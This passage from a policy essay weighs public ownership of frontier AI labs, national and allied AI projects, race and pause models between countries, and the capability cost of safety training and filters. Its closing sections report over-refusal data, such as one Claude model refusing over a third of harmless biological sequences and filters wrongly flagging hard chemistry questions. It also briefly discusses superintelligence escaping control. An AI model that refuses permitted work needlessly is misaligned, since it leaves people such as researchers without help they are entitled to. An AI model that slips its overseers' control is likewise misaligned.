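| | Effort on cutting costs | Effort on improving quality | Net benefit to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| Private owner | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Public manager, irreplaceable (λ = 1) | 0.44 | 1 | 4.8 |
| Public manager, easily replaced (λ = 0.25) | 0.05 | 0.06 | 1.7 |

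The private owner's cost cutting saves $8 million, but it takes $4 million of effort and does $4 million of damage, so society gains nothing from it. The easily replaced public manager does hardly any damage, but also does little to cut costs or improve the service. Public ownership is better in this example only if the people who run the service have a strong enough reason to improve it.

Hart and colleagues favor private weapons makers because a contract can specify how a weapon must perform, and because invention is very important in that industry. But they would keep the armed forces public. A government can dismiss a general it suspects of treason, but it might have to wait for a private army to break its contract before it could act, and by then it could be too late.

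Like a weapons maker, a frontier lab depends on invention, but nobody can yet write a full specification for a safe model, and a breach might become obvious only after a disaster. The case for public control over what happens to a dangerous model therefore seems stronger than the case for public management of the research that produces it.

The basic model also assumes that the government acts in society's interest. When Hart and colleagues drop this assumption, they find that corrupt politicians privatize too much, because they can extract larger bribes by selling a public asset cheaply. Politicians who want to reward their supporters with jobs keep too much under state ownership.

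### The proposals of 2026

Most of the people who proposed public ownership in 2026 gave wealth and power as reasons alongside safety. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, would have the government wait until the companies fail financially. "If the US is smart, it will catch the companies as they fall," they write. (This Sanders is Nathan Sanders, not the senator.)

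They would divide each company in two. National laboratories under congressional oversight would develop the models, and local or regional utilities would run them for the public. The government could limit the computing power used for training after weighing its costs and benefits. The laboratories would aim to make AI useful rather than to replace people with AGI, a goal the essay calls "fanciful and anti-social".

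The plan would change who decides how fast two labs move, but Google, Meta and xAI could keep racing. Its condition is also far from being met, since investors were preparing to buy shares in Anthropic at a $2 trillion valuation. A lab that has run out of money is already under pressure to train less, so the plan would take effect when this danger was lower.

In a May 2026 article in The Business Times, the economists Taimur Baig and Anthony Annett argued for nationalizing parts of the AI industry, and they didn't make their proposal conditional on a collapse. DBS's *AI and National Interest with Dr. Anthony Annett*, a podcast in which they discuss the article, lists their reasons as "public safety, strategic importance, distributional fairness, and common imperative". It also mentions a milder option, in which the public sector would hold a substantial part of the industry's equity.

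Their main safety argument is an analogy with nuclear technology, which states control because it can produce weapons as well as electricity. *Who should own AI?*, a reply to them in the Business Times, objects that a government can restrict access to uranium but not to code that people have already copied onto millions of laptops. The reply concedes that the analogy works better for the most capable models. These models also matter most for a race between frontier labs, so the objection is stronger against nationalizing the whole industry than against nationalizing its leading labs.

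Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the most detailed plan, the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, on June 18, 2026. It would give the public half of each large AI company through a one-time tax paid in stock. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) puts the threshold at $200 million in annual sales. Companies with other businesses would have to separate them from their AI business within 90 days, according to Thomson Reuters' *Sanders calls for tax on systemically important AI activity payable in equity*.

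*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, describes a seven-member commission that would cast the votes. The president would nominate the members from a bipartisan list provided by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. The commission could block decisions it thought harmful. Sanders says that Americans "must have the ability to slow it down".

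Of these plans, the senator's comes closest to the single owner in Gan's formula. A fund that owned half of every lab would get half of the prize whichever lab won, so it would gain nothing when one lab beat another. The labs wouldn't have to merge. Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50% public ownership of US AI firms* reports that the commission would control half the votes. That is enough to defeat a proposal, but not to pass one if all the private shareholders oppose it. The commission could probably stop a merger or a new board more easily than an ordinary training run, because managers don't usually put training runs to a shareholder vote.

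Some heads of AI companies have also discussed nationalization. Futurism quotes Sam Altman as saying in early 2026 that it "might be better" if building AGI were a government project, though he added that he didn't know and that it "doesn't seem super likely on the current trajectory". Alex Karp, who runs the software company Palantir, thinks nationalization is likely and fears it. He said he had spent six months telling other technology executives "we're going to be nationalized", according to Fortune (2026), which links the political pressure to layoffs that companies blame on AI.

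### OpenAI's offer of a stake

Altman's own proposal was much smaller. *OpenAI proposes 5% stake for US government amid Washington pressure* (Avcioglu, 2026) summarizes a Financial Times report that OpenAI had offered the government 5% of the company, worth about $42.6 billion at its March valuation. Altman suggested that the other leading American developers give up the same share and that a public fund hold the stakes. He had first raised the idea of a stake with the Trump administration in early 2025.

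He discussed it with President Trump, two members of the cabinet and Senator Sanders, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Reportedly Floats Giving 5% Stake To Government*. As of that July 2026 report, the talks were at an early stage and none of the other companies had said whether it would join. SAN notes that the fund would probably need an act of Congress.

The fund was modeled on Alaska's, which pays residents a yearly dividend from the state's oil wealth. Altman said the purpose was to let the public share the gains from AI. A 5% shareholder can't normally decide when a lab trains or releases a model, so the offer would have given the public a share of the profits from moving fast while the company still decided how fast to move.

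### A shareholder that is also the regulator

A government that owns shares in AI companies has a financial reason to want them to grow. In *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, Kalash (2026) warns that the government may then become less willing to investigate them, hold them liable for harm or enforce competition law. The state would be shareholder, customer and regulator at once. Kalash thinks companies might offer a small stake for this reason, as a kind of political insurance.

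Schneier and Nathan Sanders, who favor nationalizing failed labs, oppose the senator's plan on the same grounds. In *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan* (2026), they say that companies expect to gain more from favorable policies than they give up in stock. They would prefer that the government tax the companies' energy use and develop its own AI.

The size of the conflict depends on the size of the stake. If a delay cost OpenAI $3 billion, a 5% shareholder would lose $150 million, which is trivial for the federal government. The 21% corporate tax already gives the government a larger interest in company profits than a 5% stake would.

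The senator's fund would be different. His office estimates that it would be worth $7 trillion and that a 5% dividend would pay everyone in America more than $1,000. A slowdown that cut the companies' value by a tenth would cost the fund $700 billion and reduce each person's yearly payment by about $100. By Jones's method, described earlier, reducing a person's risk of death by 0.1 percentage points is worth $10,000, so citizens might still be better off. But they would see their payments fall without seeing the reduction in risk, and politicians would have to answer for the smaller payments.

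Kalash proposes keeping the state's shares in a separate fund with few or no votes, away from any ministry that regulates or buys AI. Independent regulators and courts would enforce the same safety rules as before. This should reduce the conflict, but it also gives up the control that might have slowed the labs. A golden share instead addresses the conflict by giving the government a veto but none of the profit. Anyone whose main concern is safety should prefer the golden share, but Altman's offer and Kalash's advice both point toward a passive stake.

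### The cost of slow government

Critics also argue that governments are bad at building new technology. The Business Times' reply to Baig and Annett says that bureaucracies favor caution and accountability over the rapid trial and error that leads to breakthroughs. It concedes that nationalized labs might produce safer AI, but predicts that they would produce "slower and less capable AI". The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that officials would end up choosing which firms and technical ideas to support, a choice that markets make by letting many firms experiment. *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* (Ma, 2026) reports that David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, opposes even government shareholdings.

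These objections are weaker if the problem is that private labs go too fast, because slower development would then be one of the benefits of state ownership. A government that owned the labs would still have to weigh the danger of moving fast against what people lose by waiting.

Slow safety research would be more serious. Hart and colleagues give a reason to expect it, since a public manager has little incentive to make improvements of any kind. Slower progress in safety research would also reduce the benefit of delay. In Gan's calibration, if the labs learned nothing from safety research, delay would only add to the danger, because people would spend more time living with models that were no better understood.

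A moderate loss of productivity does much less harm in the model. If safety research produced a quarter less knowledge each month, the risk under either a common rule or a single owner would rise from about 6% to 7%. This suggests that a fairly inefficient public owner could still be much safer than three efficient private labs in a race. This would require the owner to choose to go slowly and foreign labs not to overtake it.

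Civil service pay could make the loss larger. Schneier and Nathan Sanders want to move the best-paid researchers to civil service salaries and let those who object leave. In the model of Hart and colleagues, public employees who are hard to replace have better incentives because the government has to share the gains with them. Strict pay scales would prevent that sharing, and some of the researchers who left would presumably join the remaining private or foreign labs.

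### Control without ownership

A government may be able to get most of the control it wants over private labs without buying a stake in them. Soft nationalization means growing government control of these labs through rules, contracts and security requirements. The government could decide which customers may use a model, require security clearances for staff, put officials inside the labs or control how the labs use their computing power. (The R Street Institute uses "soft nationalization" for equity stakes, which are almost the opposite because they can bring ownership without control.)

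The government has already used one such power to interrupt sales at a leading lab in which it owned no shares. In June 2026, Anthropic disabled access to its most advanced models, Mythos and Fable, to comply with a government directive on export controls. Avcioglu reports that the company got permission to restore access after it took steps to resolve officials' safety concerns.

Soft nationalization is usually easier than a takeover. The frontier labs at Google and Meta are tightly integrated with the rest of each company, and separating them would take years of legal and political work. Soft nationalization also lets a government add powers one at a time as its concerns grow. A government alarmed enough about AI might overcome the obstacles to full nationalization, but by then it might already have the powers it wanted.

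Ownership still has an advantage in situations that no rule covers, which is the central point of Hart and colleagues' theory. If a lab's agents began to behave in a strange way that no law addressed, an owner could shut them down that afternoon, while a regulator would first have to find the legal power to do so. A law could narrow this gap by giving the regulator broad emergency authority. It would be harder to change the incentives of private shareholders, who would still profit from speed and have reason to challenge the regulator's orders or tell it as little as possible.

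Soft nationalization also doesn't guarantee a slower race. A government that controls access to models and data center security may never limit research. The labs' hurdle would fall to 0.25% only if the government used its powers to impose a common pace.

### Designing a government project

Hastings-Woodhouse describes how the government could bring AGI development under its direct control more safely, but takes no position on whether it should. Technical teams would report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, such as every quarter, and whenever the computing power behind a model grew by a set amount or a model showed one of a list of dangerous abilities. The thresholds for reporting would be well below those for stopping work, to give the leaders time to react.

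Either the leaders or the technical staff could call an emergency pause. Before each new stage, the project would have to make the case that continuing was safe. A separate team would estimate the probability of catastrophe, so that the people managing the risks didn't assess their own work. Employees could object to a decision through a representative who would keep their names secret.

Urgent warnings would go through something like CRITIC, a US system that alerts the president and other senior officials to immediate threats. CRITIC began in 1959, and in its first year it cut the time that intelligence about such threats took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

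Many of these safeguards, including outside scrutiny and the power to block a dangerous model, resemble the ones Amodei wants to impose on private companies. They would still be necessary under state ownership. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that a careless central project could damage national security more than leaving development in private hands would.

The strongest safeguard in the design is a board of technical experts that could refuse to let the project train a new model or give an existing model more access. Private shareholders would no longer lose money when the board refused, but the project's political leaders might still want to finish quickly. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore proposes that Congress give the board its authority by law. The law would also need to protect board members from dismissal, because they would find it hard to stop a project the president wanted to complete if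 the president could replace them.

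## The case that a state owner would race too

A government that owned every frontier lab in its country could end the race between them, but it would still have rivals abroad. Critics of nationalization therefore argue that state ownership would only move the race from companies to countries. Like a lab, a government would hurry to avoid falling behind its rivals, and it might hurry more because it would have military power to protect as well as revenue.

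### Two countries instead of three labs

Gan's hurdle for a racing lab, Nr + κ(N−1)π, gives a rough idea of how much of the problem would remain. Suppose the United States and China each merge their labs into one national project, so that N is 2. The prize share, π, rises from 50% to 60%, because there are fewer competitors whose ordinary business counts toward the total. The hurdle is then

2 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 1 × 0.6 = 5.0% a month.

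This is less than the 8.3% for three racing labs, but 20 times the 0.25% for a single owner without rivals.

A fairer comparison includes the foreign competitor from the start. If three American labs are already racing against an equally strong Chinese one, N is 4 and the hurdle is 10.6%. The four labs finish the takeoff in less than 15 months, with an 81% risk of catastrophe. Two national projects would take almost 28 months, with a 53% risk. In this model, nationalization on both sides makes the world safer even though the two states still race, but the risk stays far above the 6% for a single owner with no rival.

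These figures are only illustrative, because Gan built the formula for companies in one country that compete for a commercial prize. States may care more than companies about their citizens' lives, but also more about military advantage, and these differences have opposite effects. Suppose that in a disaster a state would lose its whole stake in the race and also suffer harm worth four times that stake. The expected loss from each unit of hazard is then five times as large, so the hurdle falls to a fifth of its original level. If military advantage instead makes being early twice as valuable, κ doubles.

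| What the two states care about | Hurdle per month |
|---|---|
| The same things as labs | 5.0% |
| Being early counts twice as much | 9.5% |
| A disaster also costs them four times their stake | 1.0% |
| Both | 1.9% |

The additional losses would have to be 19 times the stake to lower the hurdle from 5.0% to 0.25%. That is possible, since everyone else loses 50 times as much as the lab's owners in the invented example. But a government may count only its own citizens' losses, and it has to believe that the danger is real.

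### The argument for getting there first

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a government project in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He writes that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost every mental task, "will give a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons" (quoted in Katzke and Futerman, *The Manhattan Trap*, 2024). Advocates of this view think a race is inevitable and that relying on international cooperation may be naive. They want a coalition of democracies to win the race with something like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. In 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that Congress fund such a program.

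Wanting to win doesn't necessarily mean neglecting safety. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from the research organization Forethought, points out that one project with all the West's computing power might increase the American lead over China. The project could then use part of that lead to pause between human-level AI and superintelligence, when Forethought thinks safety work would be especially valuable.

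How long the pause could last depends on how quickly the rival catches up. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a leading country and a follower six months behind it. The follower makes progress partly through its own research and partly by learning from the leader, and it has less to learn as the gap closes. Let u be the contribution of learning from the leader, divided by that of the follower's own research, at the moment the leader stops. If the follower's own research goes at a steady speed, it needs

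(1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u

times the original lead to catch up. If u is 4, this comes to about 2, so a six-month lead buys a 12-month pause. A follower that learned nothing from the leader would catch up in six months. A rival that mostly copies is therefore less of a threat to a leader that stops than its distance behind suggests.

Gan takes the 12 months from the AI Futures Project and infers that the follower initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader. Nobody has measured this share. With these numbers, the risk of a catastrophe in either country is 80% if both race at full speed. If the leader pauses for 12 months but continues its safety research, the risk falls to 29%. If both countries pause for 12 months, it falls only slightly further, to 27%.

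The leader could also slow down without stopping. As long as it uses about 0.86% of its computing power for research, the follower never overtakes it, and the leader's takeoff lasts about 47 months instead of 18. The 0.06% share that suits an owner without rivals would be too low to keep the lead. In this model, a foreign rival limits how slowly a government can go but doesn't force it to race at full speed.

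This is a strong argument for a national project that is willing to slow down, but it depends on two assumptions. The first is that the danger from both countries ends when one of them finishes, for example because the winner intervenes to stop the other's project. If the follower finishes its own project anyway, even a two-year pause by both countries leaves the risk at 79%, compared with 7% if the first to finish ends the danger. The second is that the follower has far less computing power. If it had as much as the leader, it would close the same six-month gap in 4.4 months.

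In this model, some rules that make the leader's own development safer also increase the total risk. These include a monthly ceiling on risk and a required wait, similar to Amodei's fourth principle, before a lab uses a new model for research. Such rules slow the leader most near the end of the takeoff, when a follower that catches up would also have very capable systems. A government that owned its labs would face the same problem if it chose to slow down at that stage.

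### How a rival might react

Forethought doubts that merging the American labs would increase the US lead over China. China might merge its own labs in response, perhaps more efficiently. Bureaucracy and less variety of ideas might slow the American project, and China might try to obstruct it, for example by blockading Taiwan. China would probably find it harder to steal a model from one well-protected project, but it would also put more effort into trying. Leaders who had created the project to beat China might also find it politically difficult to pause, however far ahead they were.

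Forethought's best guess is that the race between the two countries would intensify. It also thinks a single project would probably be bad overall, mainly because it would concentrate so much power, but stresses that this is very uncertain. It adds that regulation could reduce racing among private labs without a merger.

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) compares private projects, a national project and one the United States would run with its allies. He ranks them from 1 (best) to 3 (worst) on seven properties.

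| Property | Private | National | Allied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure against theft | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Avoids a harmful race | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Peaceful | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Hard for its owner to misuse | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Belfield ranks a national project above private ones on safety, partly because of market pressure and externalities. But he ranks it last for avoiding a race and keeping the peace. Other states might fear that its owner would use the AI against them, and could respond by cutting corners on safety or threatening conflict. The rankings are his own judgment and don't show how large the differences are. If the two countries are already racing, a national project may add little to the fear that private American labs have created.

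Katzke and Futerman argue that racing is dangerous for the same reasons that make it seem necessary. If superintelligence would let one country defeat all others, even those with nuclear weapons, its rivals have reason to stop the project before it is finished. They might attack data centers with cyber weapons or conventional missiles and hope the war stayed limited. A country could avoid a serious risk of conflict only if its rivals didn't understand what was at stake, didn't know about the project, or believed they could win the race themselves.

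That last possibility complicates Forethought's hopeful scenario. A rival has less reason to attack if it expects to win, but it expects to win only if the race is close, and a close race leaves little time for safety. A long lead provides that time but gives the rival more reason to interfere.

Katzke and Futerman also point out that slow progress in AI would be unlikely to give one country a decisive advantage, because others could see it coming and keep up. A decisive advantage would require a very fast jump in capability, which would leave engineers the least time to learn how to control the system. Finally, the few people in charge of such a system would have as great an advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies, and could use it to end the democracy the project was meant to defend.

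All of this depends on superintelligence being decisive. If AI's military value grows gradually, governments have much less reason to launch a crash program or a preemptive attack. Ordinary military and commercial rivalry could still make them hurry.

### Would a country rather race alone?

Nearly everyone in this debate agrees that two countries would be better off if neither raced. They disagree about what a country would do if it knew its rival would hold back. The payoffs below, which the authors chose to illustrate their arguments, give one country's result in each case.

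| Outcome | Gan | Katzke and Futerman |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 2.5 | 10 |
| This country races alone | 3.2 | 2 |
| Both race | 1.0 | 1 |
| Only the rival races | 0.6 | 0 |

With Gan's payoffs, a country does better by racing whether or not its rival races, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. Neither country can rely on the other's promise to hold back unless something deters cheating. With Katzke and Futerman's payoffs, a country prefers to hold back if its rival does, and races only because it fears the rival will race. They call this a trust dilemma. By their numbers, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too.

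Which description is right depends largely on the size of the danger. In Gan's example, control over AI is worth 4 to whichever country gets it, survival is worth another 1, and development costs 0.8. A country that races alone has a 20% chance of catastrophe, so its payoff is 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2. If that chance were above 34%, the payoff would fall below the 2.5 from mutual restraint, and Gan's game would become a trust dilemma as well.

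Katzke and Futerman consider winning much less attractive because they add the risks of war and of losing democracy to the risk of losing control of the AI. But their argument is about informed and rational states, and they acknowledge that even such a state may take a terrible risk. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance that its own superintelligence would escape control, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't. A government that cares only about national survival, and considers being at China's mercy as bad as extinction, will build it. The same reasoning applies in the "suicide region" described earlier.

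### What governments have done

The US government has so far talked as if it prefers to race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Trump as declaring "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and insisting that the United States will stay ahead of China. His administration has promised to remove regulatory barriers it considers unnecessary, and the Accord he signed with the labs sets no limit on speed. A president with these views would have little reason to slow the labs down if the government owned them.

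Rendall and colleagues believe China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, an American national project could provoke the race it was meant to win. They recommend that the United States make AI safer on its own and in cooperation with others. But outsiders can't easily confirm what China intends, and Rendall and colleagues note that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles.

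Two conflicts between the American government and Anthropic in 2026 suggest how the government might behave as an owner. The Pentagon penalized the company for refusing to allow certain uses of its models. A state owner wouldn't have needed a penalty, because it could have removed the restrictions itself. This is evidence that a government won't always be more cautious than a company, at least about military uses.

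In June, however, the government's temporary export-control directive on Anthropic's two most advanced models was stricter than the company's own policy. The government therefore demanded fewer restrictions from Anthropic in one case and more in the other. Both conflicts were about who could use existing models and for what, so neither tested whether the government would slow the development of new ones.

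In September 2026, the United States also agreed with China, its main rival, to hold a dialogue on AI and to open a channel for discussing AI incidents. The channel could help prevent one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, which matters if Katzke and Futerman are right about the danger of war. But such talks don't limit what either country develops.

State-backed developers would be the most direct evidence of how state ownership affects caution, but there are few to study. A researcher at the Institute of Foundation Models, which the United Arab Emirates supports, has opposed a freeze on AI development. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed Chinese institute, has published safety frameworks, as private American labs have. But one researcher's opinion isn't an institution's policy, and publishing a framework is weak evidence of restraint for any lab, state-backed or private.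 Both developers are also trying to catch up with the leading American labs, so their behavior may be a poor guide to how a state would act if it were ahead. The examples show only that state backing doesn't guarantee support for a slowdown or prevent a lab from doing safety work.

### Why a pause between rivals might not last

If neither country will slow down alone, they could agree to slow down together. Gan models an agreement in which both stop making AI more capable but continue their safety research. Each pays for monitoring that might detect the other secretly resuming capability work. If a country detects this in time, it restarts its own program, and the cheater gets the race payoff of 1.0 instead of 3.2.

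Honest restraint is worth 2.5, so a country gains nothing on average by cheating if the chance of timely detection is at least (3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1.0), or 32%. That threshold is surprisingly low, but at 32% a country that cheated anyway would have a 68% chance of escaping timely detection.

The deadline for detection gets shorter as the pause goes on. Both countries keep acquiring computing power, so a cheating follower can reach the leader's level sooner. It would need 12 months at the start of the pause, 8.6 months after a year and 5.7 months after two years. To keep the same 32% chance of catching it in time, the countries must pay for more and more monitoring. In Gan's example, monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to them once the deadline drops below 6.9 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause.

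| Terms of the agreement | How long cooperation can last |
|---|---|
| Gan's example | 18.9 months |
| Both also commit to the same safety research | 25.5 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It can't start |

The AI Futures Project has proposed an American-Chinese pause from 2035 to 2040, far longer than any of these. Gan's values for survival, control and monitoring costs are invented, so the table can't be used to predict how long a real pause would last. It is still some reason for a treaty to limit the growth of computing power too, since that growth shortens the deadline.

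The model may also overstate the benefit of cheating. By Gan's figures, a follower that secretly advanced throughout a three-year pause would overtake the waiting leader, but the leader would restart on schedule and still finish the takeoff first. Cheating is therefore worthwhile only if a temporary lead is useful in itself, for example in a war.

Monitoring is a security risk as well as an expense, because inspectors who can confirm that a country is keeping its promise may also learn its military secrets. Katzke and Futerman think this problem is manageable for superintelligence. They expect that a project to build it would look different from most civilian AI development, and that a country's economy wouldn't yet depend on superintelligence. This seems optimistic, because it is hard to tell from outside what a data center is doing. They concede that arms control for AI in general is unlikely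 to succeed.

The parties would also have to decide when the limits should end. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examines treaties on nuclear weapons, biological weapons, warships and the environment, and finds that none sets specific conditions for ending the whole agreement. They mostly cover withdrawal by a single country. An AI treaty needs such conditions because many of its supporters want to resume development once it is safe. If the condition is progress in safety research, governments may disagree about whether researchers have made enough.

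Finke recommends a fixed period of restraint during which a new organization works out the conditions for relaxing the limits. Countries could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data center to date. The notice period would give the other parties some time to respond if an outsider started catching up. Finke assumes that the United States is about seven months ahead of China, so four months could use up much of that lead.

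### Joint laboratories

Several countries could instead build the most advanced AI together, so that no member has to race another. Belfield proposes a partnership between the American government, its allies and the leading Western companies. He compares it to the F-35 fighter program, in which allied countries share the costs with the United States and get access to the aircraft, though that program has had delays and cost overruns. The United States has reasons to want partners, since frontier data centers may soon cost hundreds of billions of dollars and allies control essential parts of the chip supply. Belfield also expects a project with several decision-makers to be safer and harder to misuse than a purely American one.

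Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) gives the most detailed design. The design is based on Intelsat, the organization countries set up to run communications satellites. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. All members would ban frontier training outside the project, which would hire one or more companies to do the work. Each founder would hold part of the encrypted model and have a switch that could shut down the data centers.

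The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to win most decisions alone. The most important decisions would need a two-thirds majority and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. Forethought's examples are what goals to give the AI, whether to deploy it and whether to release the model itself. They don't include the speed of training, so the United States could apparently still decide that alone.

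The project would also speed up AI development at first. Forethought wants it to train models perhaps three to ten times larger than would otherwise exist, so that it gets far enough ahead to slow down at the most dangerous stage. A purely American project would follow the same strategy, and China could react to both in the same way. In the two-player version of Gan's formula, an alliance that leaves China out is still one of two racers, so its hurdle remains 5.0%.

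Forethought hopes to weaken China's incentive to race by offering benefits to every country that stops frontier training. Those countries would get cheap access to the project's AI, a share of its equity and a promise that the project's members won't use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that kept training would lose all trade in AI. For the offer to work, China would have to believe the sovereignty promise, which is hard when an American majority controls most of the project's decisions.

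The United States would also have to want partners. To persuade it, allies could offer money, researchers and a secure supply of chips, or threaten to withhold chips and manufacturing equipment. Forethought admits that governments are far from considering such threats today, but thinks this could change if they came to believe that superintelligence was close. By then, there might be little time to negotiate. A project with many governments could also be slow and bureaucratic, and each additional member would give spies another place to steal the model from.

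Including China as an equal partner would mean it was no longer a rival, but Belfield calls a joint American-Chinese project "neither feasible nor desirable" because of the technology's military uses and the risk of espionage. Forethought would encourage China to join later, as an ordinary member. To make that easier, its proposal leaves Taiwan out of the founding group, although Taiwan is the most important link in the supply of advanced chips.

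## How much capability safety measures cost

Competition discourages safety measures only if they put a lab at a disadvantage, whether a company or a state owns it. Early studies of language models suggested that the loss of capability might be small. Askell and others (2021) and Bai and others (2022), at Anthropic, found that training small models to be helpful and harmless made them worse at other tasks, while larger models lost little or even improved. Ouyang and others (2022), at OpenAI, found losses in reading comprehension and translation, but greatly reduced them by mixing some of the original training material back in.

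### Safety training and reasoning

Newer research focuses on reasoning models, which write out their steps before answering. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) measures the safety tax on such a model as the drop in its reasoning performance after safety training.

Safety training can make a model much less capable. *Safety Tax* (2025) describes a model whose average accuracy rose by 22.64% when it was trained to reason. The researchers then trained it to handle harmful requests safely, using one of two sets of examples. Training on the DirectRefusal set cut its reasoning accuracy by 30.91%, more than the reasoning training had added. Training on the SafeChain set cut it by only 7.09%, roughly a third of the gain, but left the model giving more harmful answers than DirectRefusal did.

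SafeChain's examples came from another reasoning model, and the researchers suspected that these examples did less damage because they resembled what the model being trained already wrote. Later results support this idea. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that safety examples better matched to the model gave 30.2% and 21.2% higher reasoning accuracy than ordinary fine-tuning in two comparisons. In *ThinkSafe* (2026), the model writes its own safety examples. This made Qwen3-0.6B, a small model from Alibaba, safer than a common form of reinforcement learning did, with similar reasoning ability and much less training time.

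Some researchers have found that safety training improves reasoning. *Beyond SFT* (2025) compares supervised fine-tuning, in which a model copies example answers, with reinforcement learning, in which it is rewarded for good answers. Fine-tuning made reasoning worse and did not reliably improve safety. Reinforcement learning improved both across several tests and families of models. The result depends on the quality of the automated judges that gave out the rewards, and the researchers had not yet tried the method on larger models.

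These experiments suggest that the size of the loss depends heavily on how a lab trains the model, but they don't show that the loss always disappears. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that the methods it covers for reducing the loss still leave a slight one. Frontier labs' losses are hard to estimate because the labs rarely publish scores for the same model before and after safety training. These labs have more money and expertise than most academic researchers, so their losses may well be smaller than the worst ones in these papers.

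### Filters and wrongful refusals

The filters that labs add to finished models, called classifiers, sometimes block harmless work as well as using computing power.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a set of Anthropic filters that increased the computing power needed to run a model by 23.7%, so the same chips could answer about 19% fewer requests. The filters raised the refusal rate on ordinary user traffic by only 0.38 percentage points, but they blocked specialist questions more often. They wrongly flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad exam-style test, and 26.05% of those in GPQA, which has much harder questions. A larger filter model made fewer of these mistakes, so a lab can reduce wrongful refusals by using more computing power.

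Newer filters use computing power more selectively. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a simple probe that first checks the model's internal activity for signs of a cybersecurity request. Only the conversations it flags go to a classifier, which is a separate language model. If the probe flagged a tenth of traffic and the classifier used as much computing power as the 2025 system, the extra computation would fall from 23.7% to about 2.4%, plus the small amount the probe uses.

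Models vary greatly in how often they refuse harmless requests, even when the same company makes them. *BioFirewall* (2026) reports how three Claude models responded to biological sequences, some of which encoded toxins.

| Model | Refused toxins | Refused harmless sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.8% | 37.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.4% | 6.6% |

Opus 4.8 refused almost as many toxins as Sonnet 5, a difference within the margin of error, but less than a fifth as many harmless sequences. Most of Sonnet 5's wrongful refusals were therefore unnecessary for blocking toxins. Sonnet 5 still refuses more than a third of a biologist's requests involving these harmless sequences, and the biologist may not care whether a better filter was possible.

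People who defend computer systems have the same problem, because finding a weakness to repair it looks much like finding one to exploit it. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders have met high refusal rates across frontier models. OpenAI responded by training GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of its GPT-5.6 Sol model for vetted users, to refuse fewer requests that could serve either attack or defense. Vetting customers takes work, but it lets a lab recover some of the sales it would otherwise lose by filtering requests.

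### One model with two sets of safeguards

Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same trained model with different safeguards, so comparing them shows how much capability the safeguards take away. Anthropic sells Fable 5.1 to the general public with filters for dangerous work in biology and cybersecurity. When a filter flags a request, an older and usually weaker Claude model normally answers instead. Anthropic gives vetted customers access to Mythos 5.1, which has looser filters.

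Anthropic reports scores for both models on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 difficult computing tasks in areas such as physics simulation and computational biology. Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, a difference of 5.1 percentage points. Each score has a standard error of about 1.6 to 2 points, so the true difference could be from almost nothing to about 10 points. The previous pair had a similar gap, with 45% for Mythos 5 and 42% for Fable 5.

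Fable 5.1 scored 13.8 points higher than Fable 5, which Anthropic had released 12 weeks earlier. At that rate, the safeguards lowered its score by the equivalent of four or five weeks of progress on this test. Fable 5.1 still led with the safeguards, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 52.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 37.3%.

The filters can affect many jobs while changing little of the work. In a test that asked the model to rebuild software from scratch, the weaker model was used at least once in 72% of the runs but handled less than 1% of the steps. In another test, on office and online tasks, the filters triggered a switch to the weaker model in 11 of 324 attempts and ended four others. Those four counted as failures, which lowered the score by at most 1.2 percentage points.

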